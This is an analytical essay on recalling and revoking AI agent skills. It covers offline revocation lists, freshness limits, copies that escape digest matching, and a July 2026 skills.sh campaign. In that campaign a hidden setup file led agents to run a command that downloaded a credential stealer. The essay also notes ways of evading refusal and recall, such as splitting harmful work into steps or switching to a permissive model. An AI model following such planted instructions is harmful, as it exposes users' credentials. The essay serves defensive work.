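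A simpler method is to let the owner approve a skill's digest instead of requiring a signature, just as the owner's approval can already replace a registry's renewal. Any edit changes the digest and would trigger a new request, so the runtime should show what has changed. The approval must come from a person, for example through the operating system's password prompt, because agents can write skills too and the check would be pointless if an agent could approve its own.

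On personal machines, a reasonable default is to always refuse revoked skills and to allow unsigned ones after this kind of approval. Some people will approve malware, but the runtime can still block it later if its digest is added to the revocation list. Employers can refuse all unsigned skills, provided they sign staff-written ones quickly enough that people don't look for a way around the rule.

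## What happens when the machine is offline

A runtime can refuse a recalled skill only if its revocation list includes that skill, and an offline machine can't fetch a new list. As the old list ages, the runtime must either run skills that someone may have recalled or refuse skills that are probably fine.

### Why a signature works offline and a revocation doesn't

A signature is evidence that the holder of a private key endorsed a skill's exact bytes, and later events can't change that. A laptop that has the skill, its signature and the trust anchor can check the signature offline.

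"Nobody has revoked this skill" is a statement about the present. It can be true in the morning and false in the afternoon, although the skill's files stay the same. The problem for an offline machine follows in four steps:

1. To know that a skill is still acceptable, the runtime needs a recent statement from whoever can revoke it.
2. A signed, dated revocation list shows what the registry had revoked on that date, and nothing about the days since.
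3. An offline machine receives no newer list, whether the registry has revoked nothing, its servers have failed, or an attacker has blocked the notice.
4. The machine holds the same data in all of these cases, so the runtime has to make the same decision in all of them.

Suppose a laptop goes offline on Monday evening with that day's revocation list, and the registry revokes the invoice-check skill on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the laptop's disk is identical to what it would have been without the revocation. Any rule that would let the skill run if it hadn't been revoked therefore also lets it run after it has been, and better cryptography would not change this.

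A certificate's end date limits the damage when an offline machine misses a revocation. APNIC (2026), the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, argues that trust is never eternal and that certificates shouldn't imply it is. The certificate standard defines an end date that means "forever", but APNIC considers using it incredibly foolhardy. A skill with no expiry date has the same weakness. Even with *V'CER* (2022), a design for checking certificates on networks with limited capacity, a device with outdated data still accepts a recently compromised certificate.

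### Soft-fail and hard-fail

When a revocation check gets no answer, a soft-fail rule lets the skill run and a hard-fail rule blocks it.

| Situation | Soft-fail | Hard-fail |
|---|---|---|
| The user is on a plane and the skill is sound | The skill runs | The user loses a sound skill |
| The user is on a plane and the registry has revoked the skill | The recalled skill runs | The runtime blocks it |
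| An attacker is hiding the revocation | The recalled skill runs | The runtime blocks it |
| The registry's servers are down | Skills run as usual | Every skill stops for every user |

Web browsers mostly chose soft-fail. Adam Langley, a Chrome engineer, gives the reasons in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). Revocation servers sometimes fail to answer. Hotel Wi-Fi often shows a login page that needs a certificate while blocking the server that could confirm it. If every browser used hard-fail, an attacker could take down many websites by flooding one certificate authority's servers with traffic. *F-PKI* (2021), a proposed redesign of web certificates, concludes that hard-fail requires highly available, redundant servers, which a skill registry would also need if its failure could stop agents everywhere.

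Langley had already argued in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012) that soft-fail made live checks almost worthless. To use a revoked web certificate, an attacker has to intercept the victim's connection to the site, and anyone who can do that can usually block the revocation check too. Under soft-fail, the browser then accepts the certificate. Langley compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The check was also slow, taking a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second.

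The next day, Ralph Holz objected on a mailing list that the revocation check would still work unless the attacker controlled the user's gateway to the internet. Langley (2012), in *State of SSL-brokenness*, answered that it was hard to imagine an attacker who could intercept the web traffic but not the check. Even if the two took different routes, a large network operator could redirect the check. An attacker near the website's server might not interfere with the check, but could get new certificates from other authorities, so revoking one would achieve little.

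Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* makes a stronger reply. If a browser downloaded the full revocation list earlier, over a trusted network, the list still works when an attacker blocks the connection. Langley answered in ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014) that browsers seldom had such a list. They preferred to check certificates individually, and Windows downloaded a list only after storing 50 answers for the same authority. Langley thought arguments like Netcraft's supported sending lists to browsers in advance, which Chrome was already doing. Both accept that a stored list helps if it arrived after the revocation and before the attack.

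The case for soft-fail is also stronger for skills than for websites. Langley conceded in 2014 that soft-fail is "still valuable" for signed programs, because an attacker can email someone a program without controlling their network, and blocking the revocation check as well is much harder. Most people who upload malware to a skill registry don't control the victim's network either, and an honest publisher who released a defective skill isn't trying to block the check.

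The advantage lasts only until a malicious skill runs on the machine and blocks the revocation list. A user who wants to keep a recalled skill can also block the list.

### Apple's slow certificate checks in November 2020

Developers sign Mac apps with certificates that Apple can revoke. Apple has tried both a stored list and live queries to check for revoked certificates. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Checks on executable code in Catalina and Big Sur* (2020), older versions of macOS appear to have looked up certificates in a local database. Apple updated the database only periodically, so a Mac could accept a revoked signature for a couple of weeks. Apple later switched to live OCSP queries.

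On 12 November 2020, Apple released macOS Big Sur, and the demand overwhelmed its servers. The ones that answered certificate queries stopped responding. Engadget's *Apple's Gatekeeper issues might have slowed down your Mac earlier* reports that for about half an hour, third-party apps took minutes to open or didn't open at all, even on Macs that had not installed Big Sur.

Apple had intended the check to be soft-fail. Daring Fireball's *MacOS Big Sur Launch Overwhelmed Apple’s CDN* (2020) explains that a Mac with no network connection skipped the check and opened the app. The software apparently didn't allow for a reachable server that never answered, so connected Macs kept waiting. Soft-fail needs a short time limit, or a slow server can have much the same effect as hard-fail. A runtime that checks a list on its own disk doesn't have to wait for a server.

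The failure also drew attention to the privacy of the checks. Macs sent the queries unencrypted and kept each answer for only five minutes, so an eavesdropper could often work out which app someone had just opened. MacRumors' *Apple Addresses Privacy Concerns Surrounding App Authentication in macOS* (2020) reports that Apple responded by saying it had never combined data from the checks with information about users or their devices. Apple also promised that within a year it would introduce an encrypted protocol, strong protection against server failure, and a way for users to opt out.

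Apple kept some of these promises. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple should help Ukraine by fulfilling its promises* (2022) found that Macs encrypted the queries and kept answers for 12 hours. The Macs also seemed to open apps without waiting for an answer. Blocking Apple's servers with a firewall caused little delay in the same tests. This is convenient, but it also lets a user or an attacker avoid the check.

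Apple did not deliver the opt-out. *Apple Memory Holes OCSP Preference* (2023) reported that the list of promises was gone from Apple's support page by 26 September 2023. 9to5Mac later reported that Apple had introduced the encrypted protocol and stopped collecting IP addresses, but found no sign of the opt-out. Apple's *Safely open apps on your Mac* still describes online revocation checks.

Because a Mac keeps answers for 12 hours instead of five minutes, a short server failure no longer affects recently opened apps. But the Mac may also accept a newly revoked certificate for up to 12 hours.

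### Choosing a freshness limit

A skill runtime can make the same tradeoff with a freshness limit, *G*, the maximum age of revocation data it will accept. The runtime uses soft-fail until its list is *G* days old and hard-fail after that. It should measure the list's age from the date the registry signed it, because a list downloaded today may already be a week old.

Suppose a company's 10,000 machines all go offline just after fetching a new list. A minute later, the registry revokes a skill that is installed on every machine. The offline periods below are invented and cover machines that people keep using, since a machine that is switched off can't run the skill.

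| Time offline | Machines (invented) |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 9,000 |
| 3 days | 700 |
| 14 days | 200 |
| 60 days | 60 |
| Permanently | 40 |

Each machine can run the revoked skill until it reconnects or its list reaches the limit. If the list reaches the limit first, the machine can't run any of its skills until it gets a new list. The next table counts both effects over the first 60 days, in machine-days (one machine for one day).

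| *G* | Longest use of the revoked skill | Machines locked out | Machine-days with the revoked skill usable | Machine-days locked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 1,000 | 5,500 | 9,900 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 300 | 8,700 | 6,700 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 100 | 12,400 | 3,000 |
| No limit | No end on 40 machines | 0 | 15,400 | 0 |

With a limit of seven days, for example, the 9,000 machines that reconnect after 12 hours account for 4,500 machine-days of exposure. The 700 that reconnect after three days add 2,100, and the other 300 add seven days each, or another 2,100.

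In every row, the last two columns add up to 15,400. A freshness limit changes how many offline days people spend exposed to the revoked skill and how many they spend without any skills, but not the total.

The example exaggerates the benefit of a short limit, because few skills are installed on every machine. If only 1% of the machines had the revoked skill, a seven-day limit would leave 87 machine-days of exposure, but lockouts would still total 6,700 machine-days. Cutting the limit to one day would prevent 32 machine-days of exposure and add 3,200 of lockout. That is worthwhile only if a day of exposure is more than 100 times as bad as a day without skills. A day of exposure could be that bad if the skill steals passwords, but hardly if it miscalculates tax. Any machine that stays offline past the limit is locked out even when the registry has revoked nothing.

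The employer or user should therefore choose the limit, since they bear the consequences of both kinds of mistake. Seven days seems a reasonable default for an office with a few travelling staff. Expiry dates set a separate limit. A skill that expires after 47 days and is renewed every 23 days has between 24 and 47 days left when a machine loses contact, so some skills would expire before a 30-day freshness limit took effect.

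### Laptops with local models and air-gapped sites

Many agents can't work offline because their models run on an AI company's servers. If the runtime can reach the model but not the revocation list, the cause is probably a registry failure or a blocked address. The AI company could relay the registry's latest signed list over the same connection as the model's answers. An attacker on the network would then have to cut the agent off from its model to hide a revocation, and the runtime could use a short freshness limit without locking out many people.

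A model that runs on the user's own laptop doesn't have this advantage. The model, the runtime and the skills can work for months without a connection, and during that time the runtime can only use its old list. The same applies at an air-gapped site, where the operator deliberately keeps machines off outside networks. Under any freshness limit, the 40 permanently offline machines in the example would lose their skills for good unless someone brought them new lists.

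A runtime can end up with an offline policy by accident, as Claude Code did with plugin marketplaces. Claude Code keeps a copy of each Git-based marketplace and refreshes it in the background. According to Anthropic's June 2026 documentation, if a refresh failed, Claude Code deleted the old copy and tried to download a new one. That download also failed on an offline machine, so the plugins became unavailable. By September, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would then try to restore the old copy, but did not guarantee that this would work.

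The `CLAUDE_CODE_PLUGIN_KEEP_MARKETPLACE_ON_FAILURE` setting makes Claude Code keep the old copy instead. For a recall, this amounts to soft-fail with no freshness limit. The setting can prevent an offline user from losing sound plugins, but it can also let a recalled plugin keep working indefinitely.

The setting can also leave a connected machine out of date. Anthropic recommends it for private marketplaces, where background refreshes may fail because Claude Code doesn't use the user's stored Git password for them. If a company turns on the setting without also fixing the login, its laptops could be online all day and never receive a plugin's removal in the background. Users would still receive the removal if they refreshed the marketplace by hand.

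### Skills built into container images

Claude Code doesn't automatically update plugins built into a container image and never writes to the folder that holds them, which Anthropic calls a seed directory. Commands to update or remove a marketplace there fail with a message to ask an administrator for a new image. Each time Claude Code starts, the marketplaces in the image replace any matching entries in the user's settings.

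This helps reliability, because every container starts with the same tools. But it also means a container can be online and still have a recalled skill. If the company also builds the revocation list into the image, every new container starts with a list as old as the image. A container that discards its changes when it stops also loses any newer list it has downloaded and its record of the highest list number it has seen.

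The revocation list should therefore be outside the image, in storage that the company updates separately and the container can only read. The runtime can then refuse a recalled skill even though it can't delete the files. If the list has to be inside the image, the company has to rebuild its images at intervals shorter than the freshness limit and restart the containers that use the old ones.

### Hand-carried lists and grace periods

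Someone can carry a signed revocation list to an air-gapped site. Microsoft's *Configure trusted roots and disallowed certificates in Windows* describes a similar arrangement for Windows networks, in which one connected computer downloads lists of trusted and untrusted certificates, about 1.5 MB in all, and other machines fetch them from an internal server. If the networks have no link at all, an administrator may have to move the files on a removable drive. A Windows command shows when a machine last synchronised each list, and an auditor of a skill recall would want to know the same about a machine's revocation list.

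For skills, the drive has to carry expiry renewals as well as the revocation list, or sound skills will expire. The freshness limit has to allow for the delivery schedule. If someone brings a day-old list every week, it will be eight days old by the next delivery, so a seven-day limit would lock out the site for a day each week. Allowing for one missed delivery requires a limit of 15 days.

The person who carries the list may not want the recall to succeed. In *zk-X509* (2026), a system for proving identity with an existing certificate while keeping its details private, the holder of a revoked certificate can supply an older list that is still valid but doesn't include the revocation. That typically allows 24 hours of misuse, or up to 72 with some Korean certificate authorities. A skill runtime can reject a list with a lower number than the one it has, but someone can still withhold the new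 list until the freshness limit runs out.

A grace period lets the runtime accept a revocation list past its normal limit. Microsoft's *Manage Revocation Checking Policy*, written for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2, describes a setting that extends the life of revocation data by a chosen number of hours. If the extension is always on, it only lengthens the freshness limit. Adding 48 hours to a seven-day limit makes it nine days, which also gives attackers two more days to exploit an outdated list. The extension is more useful if an administrator turns it on only during a known registry failure, or if the runtime warns the user throughout the grace period so they can reconnect before the lockout.

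### Clocks and limits on use

People can get around a freshness limit, such as an expiry date, by setting back the machine's clock. The Eclectic Light Company's *What’s happening with code signing and future macOS?* (2026) mentions that this is easier in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program.

A runtime can reject any clock reading earlier than the latest signed date it has stored, but this check is easier to fool offline. Newly signed lists keep moving the stored date forward on a connected machine, but an offline machine receives none, so its owner can set the clock back to just after that date every morning and make the list seem to age very slowly. A tamper-resistant hardware clock would prevent this, but restoring an old snapshot of a virtual machine can reset both the clock and the stored date.

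Another option is to limit how many operations an agent performs between lists, rather than how much time passes. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) studies the equivalent problem for agents' access permissions. If an agent performs *v* operations per second and its permission lasts *T* seconds after someone revokes it, the agent can perform up to *v* × *T* unauthorised operations. If the permission instead runs out after *n* operations, the agent can perform at most *n*, however fast it works. In one simulation, a time limit allowed 6,000 unauthorised operations, while a limit of 50 operations allowed 50.

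A skill runtime could, for example, allow 200 script runs before it requires a new revocation list. An occasional user might take a month to reach that number, while a runaway agent could reach it in minutes. Changing the clock would not affect the count. But an offline user who reaches the limit is locked out, just as with a time limit, and the limit does not stop a skill that can delete a folder in one run.

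### Blocking only high-risk skills

The main drawback of a freshness limit is that it locks out harmless skills, so the runtime could apply a short limit only to the dangerous ones. It could tell them apart using the declared capabilities in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*. The paper lists deleting files, using the network, starting programs, posting messages and making payments separately from reading files and making changes that the runtime can undo.

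Once the revocation list passes its age limit, the runtime could let skills read files and make reversible changes but refuse riskier actions. Blocking network access barely restricts skills while the machine is offline. The block matters most when the machine reconnects, because a skill that has collected passwords offline can send them out within seconds. The runtime should therefore fetch and apply a new revocation list before it lets any skill use the connection.

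Scripts are harder to handle because they can normally do anything the user can, whatever the manifest declares. The invoice-check skill runs one to add up totals. The runtime would have to run it in a sandbox, a restricted environment with no network access and no permission to change other files. Without a sandbox, the runtime should treat every skill that has scripts as high-risk.

Sorting skills by capability also misses those whose instructions are dangerous in themselves. A skill that contains a tested procedure for breaking into a certain kind of system may need permission only to read its own files, and a local model can explain the procedure to the user without taking any other action. The skill's publisher has little reason to label it high-risk, so the registry would have to do so before the machine goes offline.

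## Copies that a revocation does not reach

An up-to-date revocation list helps only if the machine's owner wants the recall to work and the copy on disk still matches an entry. Some owners would rather keep a recalled skill. Others have an edited, translated or rewritten version that the list doesn't cover, often without knowing where it came from.

### Holders who want to keep the skill

Certificate revocation protects people who want protection. Someone visiting their bank's website gains nothing by accepting a stolen certificate, so they have no reason to interfere with the browser's revocation check. Most people who installed a password stealer from ClawHub would likewise accept a recall if it reached them.

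If a skill contains a working method for breaking into company networks, the people most worth stopping will not want to give it up. They control the machine and the runtime, so they can turn off the revocation check, block the revocation list's address or install a runtime that has no check. They can also paste the text of SKILL.md into a chat with any model, which takes no technical knowledge.

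Recalling a harmful skill resembles copy protection. A film studio sells someone an encrypted disc, an electronics company sells them a player that can decrypt it, and both then try to limit what the buyer does with the film. A skill is harder to control than a film in one respect, because it is usually plain text.

### What happened to AACS

AACS, the encryption system for HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, included revocation from the start. Every licensed player contained secret keys, which it used with a block of data on each disc to decrypt the film. If someone extracted and published a player's keys, the licensing authority could issue a new block that didn't work with them. Studios would put the new block on later discs, which the affected player couldn't play until its owner updated it.

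*AACS* (2007), a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, identifies three limits to this defence: the authority has to know which keys have leaked, revocation protects only discs made afterwards, and it is sometimes better not to revoke. An attacker who wants to keep using a stolen player key will hide it and release the decryption keys for only a few films a week. Once the authority revokes the player key, the attacker has no reason to hide it, and publishing it unlocks every earlier disc.

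Revocation was also slow. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again*, the first discs to block the leaked keys were due in shops about three months after a player key first appeared online. One cause was a licence that gave player manufacturers 90 days' notice. Days before the discs went on sale, the company SlySoft updated its copying program to handle them. It had extracted a key from another player and kept it secret until the authority had revoked the others.

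A skill registry can publish a revocation within hours, but in other ways it is worse off than the AACS authority. New films gave people a reason to update their players. A recalled skill, like an old disc, already works and needs nothing further from its maker, so its users have less reason to update.

A registry also has to consider whether to revoke a skill at all, because people who read a public entry giving "working intrusion method" as the reason learn which skill to look for and may copy it. When lawyers demanded in April 2007 that websites take down a 16-byte AACS key, internet users posted it far more widely. For a skill like this, the registry could publish only the digest and a broad category and show the full reason to independent reviewers, but the public would then find it harder to check the decision.

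### How a copy escapes a digest-based list

| What happens to the skill | Does the folder digest match? | Do the digests of individual files match? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone forks it without changes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone edits one line of SKILL.md | No | Only for the other files |
| Someone rewords or translates the instructions | No | Only for scripts they left alone |
| Someone rewrites the scripts too | No | No |
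| An agent summarises it in its memory | No | No |
| An agent reads it and writes a new skill | No | No, unless it copies a file |

*Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives real examples of modified copies. One fork of a skill for making animated GIFs differs from the original SKILL.md only in a category label, one line in a file of about 17,000 characters. Another author reorganised a skill that tests whether websites let users open other people's records, moving the material from a SKILL.md with 26 code blocks into 24 linked files. The new SKILL.md has no code blocks but still credits the first author. Neither copy would match the digest of its original SKILL.md.

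Agents can also produce such copies without anyone trying to avoid a recall. *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Research system that improves skills by trial and error. One agent keeps notes on what worked and what failed, and another uses them to write or revise skills. If a revision doesn't improve the score on a set of test tasks, the system restores the earlier skill but keeps the notes, including the exact text of the rejected change. This stops the agent that writes skills from repeating its mistakes. After a recall, though, the notes could let it write much the same skill again.

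Someone recalling a skill from such a system would also have to remove the notes and the records of past runs. Each skill comes with a file listing the notes that inspired it, so an investigator could trace a bad skill to its notes and then look for other skills based on them.

### How much copying there is

Zhu and colleagues downloaded the SKILL.md files of 155,547 skills listed on SkillsMP, a large marketplace, and analysed the 137,470 that had enough text. Exact copies made up 14.6% of them. Using their own program, SkillReuse, which scores how similar two skills are in metadata, instructions and code, the researchers found at least one close relative for 66.8% of the skills. In 95.3% of the roughly 1.06 million matching pairs, the two skills had different authors.

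The figure for exact copies is more reliable. SkillReuse scored about 5 billion pairs, so even one false match in 10,000 would produce 500,000 wrong pairs, almost half the total. The researchers tested the program on at most a few hundred unrelated pairs, too few to reveal an error that rare. They acknowledge that its precision may differ on a real marketplace.

Some of the copying comes from accounts that collect and republish other people's skills. The ten busiest accounts published 24.7% of all the skills, so a registry could reach many copies by contacting a few people. But 56.1% of the remaining skills were still closely related to another skill.

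Names do not reliably show which skills are copies. *Agent Skills: A Data-Driven Analysis of Claude Skills* (2026) found that 46.3% of skills shared a name with at least one other, ignoring capitals and special characters, but many of these may be independent attempts at the same task. Conversely, *SkillCenter* (2026) describes two registry entries with different names, "agent-community-news" and "agent-discussion", whose SKILL.md bodies are byte-for-byte identical.

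The source hashes of those two entries differ, perhaps because each file contains its own name. A recall list could catch copies like these by including a digest of the body without the frontmatter. This digest might also have helped with the 17 "google-workspace" skills on ClawHub, if the attacker changed only the random characters in their names. It would be easy to add to a recall notice, but changing one word of the body would defeat it.

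### Exact digests and similarity matching

Similarity matching can find copies that digests miss, but it also matches unrelated skills. Zhu and colleagues compared several methods on 150 related and 150 unrelated pairs. MinHash compares short runs of characters, and TF-IDF compares words, giving more weight to rare ones.

| Method | Related pairs found | Rewritten pairs found | Unrelated pairs matched |
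|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash | 101 of 150 | 19% | 4 of 150 |
| TF-IDF | 130 of 150 | 67% | 15 of 150 |
| SkillReuse | 139 of 150 | 81% | 7 of 150 |

The rewritten pairs have the same purpose but substantially different text or code. An exact digest would miss all of them but make no false matches.

False matches are a serious problem if the runtime blocks skills automatically, because it will disable legitimate ones. Zhu and colleagues identified 22 skills that ran the ClawHavoc password stealer. The skills most similar to these had similarity scores of 0.94 to 0.96, but most were harmless, because the attackers had hidden the malware in otherwise legitimate skills. Only three of the matches led to another skill with the same malware.

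Shared templates cause false matches too. *SkillCenter* reports that two skills based on unrelated research papers had a similarity of about 0.85 because the same program had generated both outlines. Errors also multiply when software groups similar skills, because if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one group even if A and C have little in common. The largest group in the SkillsMP data has 61,651 skills, 45% of the total.

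A recall scheme should therefore use similarity to recalled skills to find others for people to review, and block only the digests that reviewers confirm. This works for public skills, but the registry can't search private copies. A runtime could compare those with recalled skills on the user's own machine and show a warning, though a user who doesn't want to stop using the skill would ignore it.

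### Skills that work with other models

A skill that one model wrote often helps another. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) had four leading models write skills from their own successful attempts at simulated robot tasks, then gave the skills to a fifth model, Kimi K3. Kimi K3 completed 48% of 50 runs without the skills and 80% to 94% with them, depending on which model had written them. One run in five reused starting conditions that the model that wrote the skill had practised on, so the improvement in new conditions may be smaller.

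*SkillOpt* (2026) tested whether skills transfer between runtimes as well as between models. A skill developed in Codex raised GPT-5.5's score on spreadsheet tasks in Claude Code from 22.1% to 81.8%, slightly above the 80.4% it scored with a skill developed in Claude Code.

The table gives some of the results for transfer between models.

| Source | Skill written with | Used by | Task | Score without skill | Score with skill |
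|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | Simulated robot | 48% | 94% |
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Real robot | 13.3% | 70% |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen-3.6-27B | Qwen-3.5-9B | Spreadsheets | 24.3% | 50.5% |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen-3.5-4B | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Mathematics | 33.0% | 67.5% |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen-3.5-4B | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Spreadsheets | 50.5% | 18.1% |
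| *SkillOpt* | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | Spreadsheets | 36.1% | 45.5% |

The drop from 50.5% to 18.1% shows that transferring a skill can also do harm. The small Qwen model had filled its skill with workarounds for its own weaknesses, and these kept the stronger Gemini model from writing complete scripts. The skill also required extra checks, which could use up Gemini's step limit before it finished. But such harm was unusual in Tang and colleagues' published results, where using another model's skill beat using no skill in 49 of 56 combinations of models and tasks.

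Other experiments had more mixed results. In 120 comparisons between models, *SkillGen* (2026) found that 42% of the transferred skills raised the score by more than five percentage points and 70% did no harm, though the 70% includes skills the system had already rejected and replaced with blanks. In *Work2Skill* (2026), GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B each did better on 64 computer tasks with the other's skills than with none, but Qwen remained far behind GPT-5.5 whichever skills it used.

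*SkillAdam* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini kept 81.3% of GPT-5.5's performance on average when it used GPT-5.5's skills. That figure overstates how well the skills transferred, because the smaller model can do some of the tasks without them. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 67.8% with the skills and, based on *SkillOpt*'s figures, about 49% without any, apparently on the same six benchmarks.

*SkillCraft* (2026) tested four models on eight hard tasks. All four completed every task with skills written by Claude, while skills written by MiniMax sometimes made a model process nearly 50% more text. Eight tasks are too few to establish that Claude's skills always transfer.

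Xie and colleagues also tested skills with their code removed. GPT-5.6 Sol's first-attempt success rate fell from 67.5% to 15%, but the rates of the other three models changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points. For those models, blocking a skill's scripts while its instructions still circulated would have achieved little.

None of these experiments involved harmful tasks, but they suggest that a dangerous procedure could also be useful to a different model if that model will follow it.

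### Safety updates and refusals

Retraining a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't change the skills it has already written, and a runtime can load those into a different model. The model that reads a skill can still refuse to follow it. A revocation list that matches digests misses reworded or translated copies, but training the reading model to refuse may stop them because the model responds to what the text means. If that model runs on its developer's servers, an update also reaches everyone who uses it there.

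Refusal works best when the harm is obvious from the instructions. It is less reliable when the skill splits the work into steps that each look harmless, or when a script does the harmful part and the model sees only the script's output. Security skills are especially difficult because a professional testing a client's network and a criminal attacking it may use the same instructions.

Someone unwilling to give up a revoked skill can also switch to a more permissive model. If they have downloaded the model, its developer can't update their copy. The replacement may be weaker, but a skill can make up some of the difference. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, Qwen-3.5-9B averaged 47.4% with skills it had developed itself, while the larger Qwen-3.6-27B averaged 39.4% without any.

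### Hosted runtimes, server-side skills and outside services

A company that runs agents on its own servers can enforce a recall even if the user objects, because the user can't modify the runtime. It can also close the account of someone who keeps uploading altered copies of a recalled skill. Li and colleagues note that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but can have the user's full privileges in Claude Code. Anyone who has the file can move it from the API to Claude Code, so blocking a skill on the company's servers doesn't stop it from running elsewhere.

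Publishers can avoid leaving copies that a revocation can't reach by keeping the skill on a server and giving users only the results. ChatGPT plugins, an earlier way to extend a model, ran on their providers' servers. OpenAI blocked new conversations with plugins on 19 March 2024 and shut the system down for everyone on 9 April. It did so after low adoption, not for safety reasons, but a recall could work the same way. However, server-side skills don't work offline, and the operator can see every use.

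Server-side skills can also leak if the server sends instructions to a model on the user's machine, where the user can read them. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the model needs the decrypted text. SIGIL can store encrypted skills, but its guarantees assume that nobody replaces the loader that decrypts them, and someone running their own model could replace it. Keeping the procedure in code on the server and returning only its output is safer.

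Even after a skill is moved to a server, someone could record an agent using it and have another agent write a new skill from the recording. *Work2Skill* already produces skills from recordings of people using computers. The move also does not affect plain-text copies that people already have.

Some skills depend on a service that its operator can shut off, such as a download site or a paid data source. Shutting it off affects every copy that uses the service, including edited ones. Zhu and colleagues confirmed 22 ClawHavoc skills, all of which led to malware that used a known control server. Blocking that server's address could have disrupted all of them without a list of digests. Attackers can move to a new server, but they then have to update the malware. This method can't stop a skill that consists only of instructions and needs no outside service.

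### How much partial reach is worth

Most people never change a default setting, so a recall can protect them even if experts can easily avoid it. Suppose 10,000 machines have a skill that steals passwords, 95% of their owners leave the revocation check on, and the list matches 85% of those owners' copies. The recall would stop 8,075 copies. Each copy mainly harms the person who has it, so the total harm would fall by roughly 81%.

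Princeton CITP judged AACS by the extra revenue it earned the studios rather than by whether anyone could break it. A recall can likewise be worthwhile without reaching every copy.

This argument is weaker when one person can remove the protection for everyone else. SlySoft's customers didn't need to know how to extract a player's keys, and someone could likewise distribute a runtime without a revocation check, or a reworded copy of a recalled skill. The danger is greater for a skill people want than for a password stealer, which nobody would knowingly install.

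The case for recall is weakest for dangerous capabilities, because the harm depends more on who has the skill than on how many people do. If only ten of 10,000 holders would ever use an intrusion skill against a real company, and those ten turn off the revocation check, a recall could reach 99.9% of the copies and prevent almost none of the attacks. It would still keep casual users from trying the skill and stop agents from choosing it on their own. But keeping such a skill from being published would be much more effective, so registries should screen for dangerous capabilities as well as malware.

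## Carrying out a recall and measuring what it reached

A recall is easiest when the people who have the skill would want it removed. Nearly everyone who installed the malicious skills that spread through skills.sh in July 2026 probably would have, but nobody had a way to disable their copies.

### The July 2026 campaign on skills.sh

Zenity Labs, which uncovered the campaign, traced it to a GitHub account called karli-paperclip. On 2 July, the attacker registered a web address that imitated Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's entire code repository, including its skills. By 5 July the copied skills, which were still harmless, were on skills.sh, where one already had 2,264 installs.

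On 11 July, the attacker put a file called `setup-installation.md` in seven places in the repository. It contained commands for installing Paperclip and described them as part of the only supported method. One command downloaded a program from the attacker's server, ran it and deleted it. On a Mac or Linux machine, the program checked 127 locations for access keys, passwords and settings, and sent what it found to the attacker.

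The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. Agents opened the setup file only when they needed to install or start Paperclip, so a reviewer who read just the main files would have missed the command.

When Zenity Labs found the skills late on 1 August, their install counts totaled more than 1.7 million. The number of people affected is unknown and probably much smaller, because anyone who installed several of the skills was counted several times. Individual skills showed nearly 300,000 installs each, so if most people installed the whole set, there were closer to 300,000 separate installations. Even that figure includes repeat installs and people whose agents never opened the setup file.

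Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and repositories within twelve hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. Li and colleagues conclude that response time was not the main constraint. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that people who had already installed the skills had to remove them by hand.

### Where a revocation would have helped

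| Point in the campaign | Would a revocation channel have helped? |
|---|---|
| 5–10 July: users install harmless copies | No, there was nothing to revoke |
| 11 July: the attacker adds the setup file | No, nobody had noticed it |
| 13 July: researchers catch a related Python package | Yes, if someone had linked it to the skills |
| 2 August: the platforms remove the skills | Yes, for copies whose setup file no agent had opened |
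| Afterwards: the attacker has stolen credentials | No |
| Afterwards: altered copies remain in other repositories | Only for copies that match an entry on the list |

The best missed opportunity to find the skills earlier came on 13 July, when researchers caught a Python package less than two hours after the attacker uploaded it to PyPI. The package sent stolen data to the same server as the skills did. A search of skills.sh for that server's address could have exposed the skills 20 days before their removal, but only if the people who monitor Python packages had shared their findings with those who monitor skills.

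The attacker controlled the whole repository, so a revocation could safely have covered everything from it. This would have included copies from before 11 July, which were harmless but could have become malicious at their next update.

### A recall in eight steps

Whoever runs the next recall could work through these steps in order.

| Step | Usual error | Visible sign of the error |
|---|---|---|
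| 1. Preserve evidence | Deleting the skill before copying it | Nobody can establish which versions were harmful |
| 2. List affected digests and derived copies | Listing only the version someone reported | Scans keep finding the same harmful file in other folders |
| 3. Withdraw the skill | Hiding the listing but leaving the source available | New installs continue |
| 4. Publish the revocation | Leaving an old list on a mirror or in a cache | A test machine fetches the list and still loads the skill |
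| 5. Notify holders | Giving only the skill's name | People delete a genuine skill with a similar name |
| 6. Replace exposed credentials | Creating new keys without cancelling the old ones | Someone logs in with an old key |
| 7. Undo the skill's changes | Deleting only the skill's folder | The skill or its instructions return in a later session |
| 8. Verify | Counting notices sent as copies disabled | The final report has no figure for machines that never responded |

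Copying the skill and its repository takes minutes, so it need not delay the withdrawal. Network logs are also worth saving, because the July program deleted itself and left few traces on the disk. One was a small marker file that stopped the program from running twice. Zenity Labs advises checking such files against other evidence, like requests to the attacker's server.

For the second step, Zenity Labs published digests of three versions of the setup file. The attacker had put identical copies of the first version in all seven places, so one file digest would have matched them all. Some skills sent the agent to another skill in the family for setup instructions. A recall should cover the referring skills too, even if their own files contain no harmful command.

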